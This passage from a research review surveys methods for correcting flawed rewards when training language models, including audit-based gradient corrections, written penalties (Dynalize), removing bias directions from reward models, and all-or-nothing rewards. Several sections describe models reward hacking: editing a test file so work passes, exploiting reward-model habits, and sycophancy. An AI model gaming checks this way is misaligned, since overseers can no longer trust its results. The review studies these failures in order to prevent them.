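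An audit supplies the missing information by establishing whether an accepted answer is really correct. Let a be the gradient of the acceptance rate, meaning the change to the model's parameters that raises it fastest, and let b be the gradient of the probability of the audited errors. The corrected update is

a − λ [b − (a·b / a·a) a],

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The term in brackets is the part of b that does not affect the acceptance rate. Subtracting it makes the errors rarer without slowing the growth in accepted answers, so every accepted error that disappears makes room for a correct answer. Without the projection, the correction at first made correct answers rarer too in one of the simpler experiments.

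The researchers tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that gave those two correctly and the rest incorrectly. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised it to 95.2%.

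These audits used the task's known answers, so they contained no mistakes. Auditing a quarter of the answers could also take a lot of human work. A run of 200 steps with 512 answers per step produces about 100,000 answers, so it could need up to about 25,000 audits. Auditing fewer answers gives noisier corrections, because each audited error represents more unaudited ones.

The proof that the correction works assumes that the audits cover all the model's errors and that the check never rejects a correct answer. Since people audit only accepted answers, they cannot discover correct answers that the check rejected. If these wrongly rejected answers become rarer quickly enough, total correctness can fall even as accepted errors decline.

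In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) say that a designer with few audits should look first for errors that are rewarded on many tasks. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a check that also accepted certain wrong answers. Because the same network answered every problem, accepting a wrong answer on one problem made that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it made it less likely.

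They then compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the check. Removing a wrong answer that the check accepted on every problem led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing wrong answers that it accepted on only one problem each led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The reward stayed above 97% in all these cases, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

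A missing unit test lets wrong programs pass on one task, whereas editing the test file works on every task. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why some studies find that training amplifies hacking and others find that models merely keep the hacks they started with. They have not tested the idea on full-sized language models.

### Correcting a reward learned from preferences

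For open-ended tasks, a designer may prefer to keep a reward model, because preferences can capture qualities that are hard to write down. Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, corrects such a model with written penalties:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply.

The penalties change during training:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits among the answers that training is reinforcing.
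2. It can write one new penalty, but only if it finds the habit in answers to at least two different prompts.
3. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list of penalties.
4. The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling replies and short stories. The reward model for counselling had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements. The table gives scores on separate benchmarks.

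| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, final | Dynalize, best | Dynalize, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but a different judge found a larger gap, with final scores of 3.54 and 4.06.

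Because Dynalize adds its signals together, a habit still raises the total reward if it increases the reward model's score by more than the penalty subtracts. This may be one reason the most common habits became rarer but did not disappear. The method also cannot act on a habit until it has appeared in several answers.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 new ones, each comparing a high-scoring answer without the discovered habits with one that had them. A model trained on the new reward still hacked it, mostly through different habits. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so it could not be used to predict that the hacking would continue.

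Some biases are simple enough to remove from inside a reward model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, most of them among the best available. An older one was biased towards long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one.

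To correct a bias, the researchers collect pairs of texts that differ mainly in one trait, such as length. A reward model represents each text as a long list of numbers, h, before it computes the score. The average difference between the long texts and the short ones gives a direction, p, scaled to length 1. The method then removes that direction:

corrected h = h − α (p·h) p,

where α is usually 1. If the score is a weighted sum of these numbers, v·h, the correction changes it by −α (p·h)(v·p). It is therefore a correction term added to the original reward, but one that can respond only to the chosen trait.

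This reduced the biases for length and confidence and, in three of the five models, for an answer's position in a list. With all the corrections together, average accuracy on a standard test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a test that used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, correcting for length raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The reward models' preference for the writing styles of particular language models was too entangled with content for a simple correction.

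### When a more accurate reward trains a worse model

In their simulation with a mediocre answer, Shang and colleagues showed that removing an error from a reward does not always help the model trained on it. They also tested whether to give partial credit.

Suppose a task has two requirements, and at first 50% of a model's answers meet only the easy one, 1% meet both and 49% meet neither. If each requirement is worth half a point, the average reward is 0.26. Their formula multiplies an answer's probability by its advantage over the average, so the half-right answers get a push of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and the fully right ones get 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. The model therefore learns to produce half-right answers first, and may keep producing them. If the reward is instead 1 for meeting both requirements and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.01, so the fully right answers get a push of about 0.01 and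 the half-right ones get a slightly negative push.

The researchers trained a small language model on prompts with two such requirements. When one requirement was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit taught both requirements and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

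Shang and colleagues value only fully correct answers, so by their standard, partial credit is an error in the reward. But even a designer who values a half-right answer at half a point may do better to train on an all-or-nothing reward, although it reflects the designer's values less accurately. An auditor might therefore fail a half-working program outright, provided that the model sometimes writes one that works.

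A reward's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its usefulness. Researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each and devised a measure that ignores ranking errors unlikely to affect training. This measure usually predicted the trained models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### What carries over from control tasks

People supply less of the correction in these experiments than the phrase "human feedback" suggests.

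| Work | Reward that stays in place | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tarek and Beheshti | Answer key | Rules written by researchers |
| Damani and colleagues, bug fixing | Unit tests | Programs corrected by people |
| Damani and colleagues, stories | Language model judge | Stories written by people |
| Damani and colleagues, Countdown | Test file that the model can edit | Solutions written by another model |
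| Moya and colleagues | Partial check of the digits | The task's known answers |
| Baldo and colleagues | Reward model trained on human preferences | Penalties that models write and apply |
| Fein and colleagues | Existing reward models | Biases chosen by researchers, with mostly synthetic example texts |

The closest counterpart to PBRR would correct an automatic check using human choices between pairs of answers, but none of these methods does this. The results from traffic, insulin and gridworld tasks are therefore only indirect evidence that such a method would work for language models.

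Some of the reasoning should still apply to language models. The model from before reinforcement learning could serve as the reference policy. In Countdown, for example, a person could compare a solution that edits the test file with an honest attempt by the earlier model. The flaw is also easy to describe in one sentence, like the flaws in the control tasks.

Human judgements may be less reliable here. It is easy to see that cars are stuck on a ramp, but hard to tell at a glance whether a long program is correct, and a unit test may be right when a reader is wrong. Reviewing disagreements between people and the proxy therefore matters more for programs and proofs. This review makes each label more expensive, but also means it is checked more carefully.

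Dynalize's retraining experiment also raises doubts about freezing a corrected reward, since the model learned new habits that exploited it. But the experiment included only one round of retraining and used pairs that models had selected. None of these studies used several rounds of new human comparisons, as PBRR does, with a language model.
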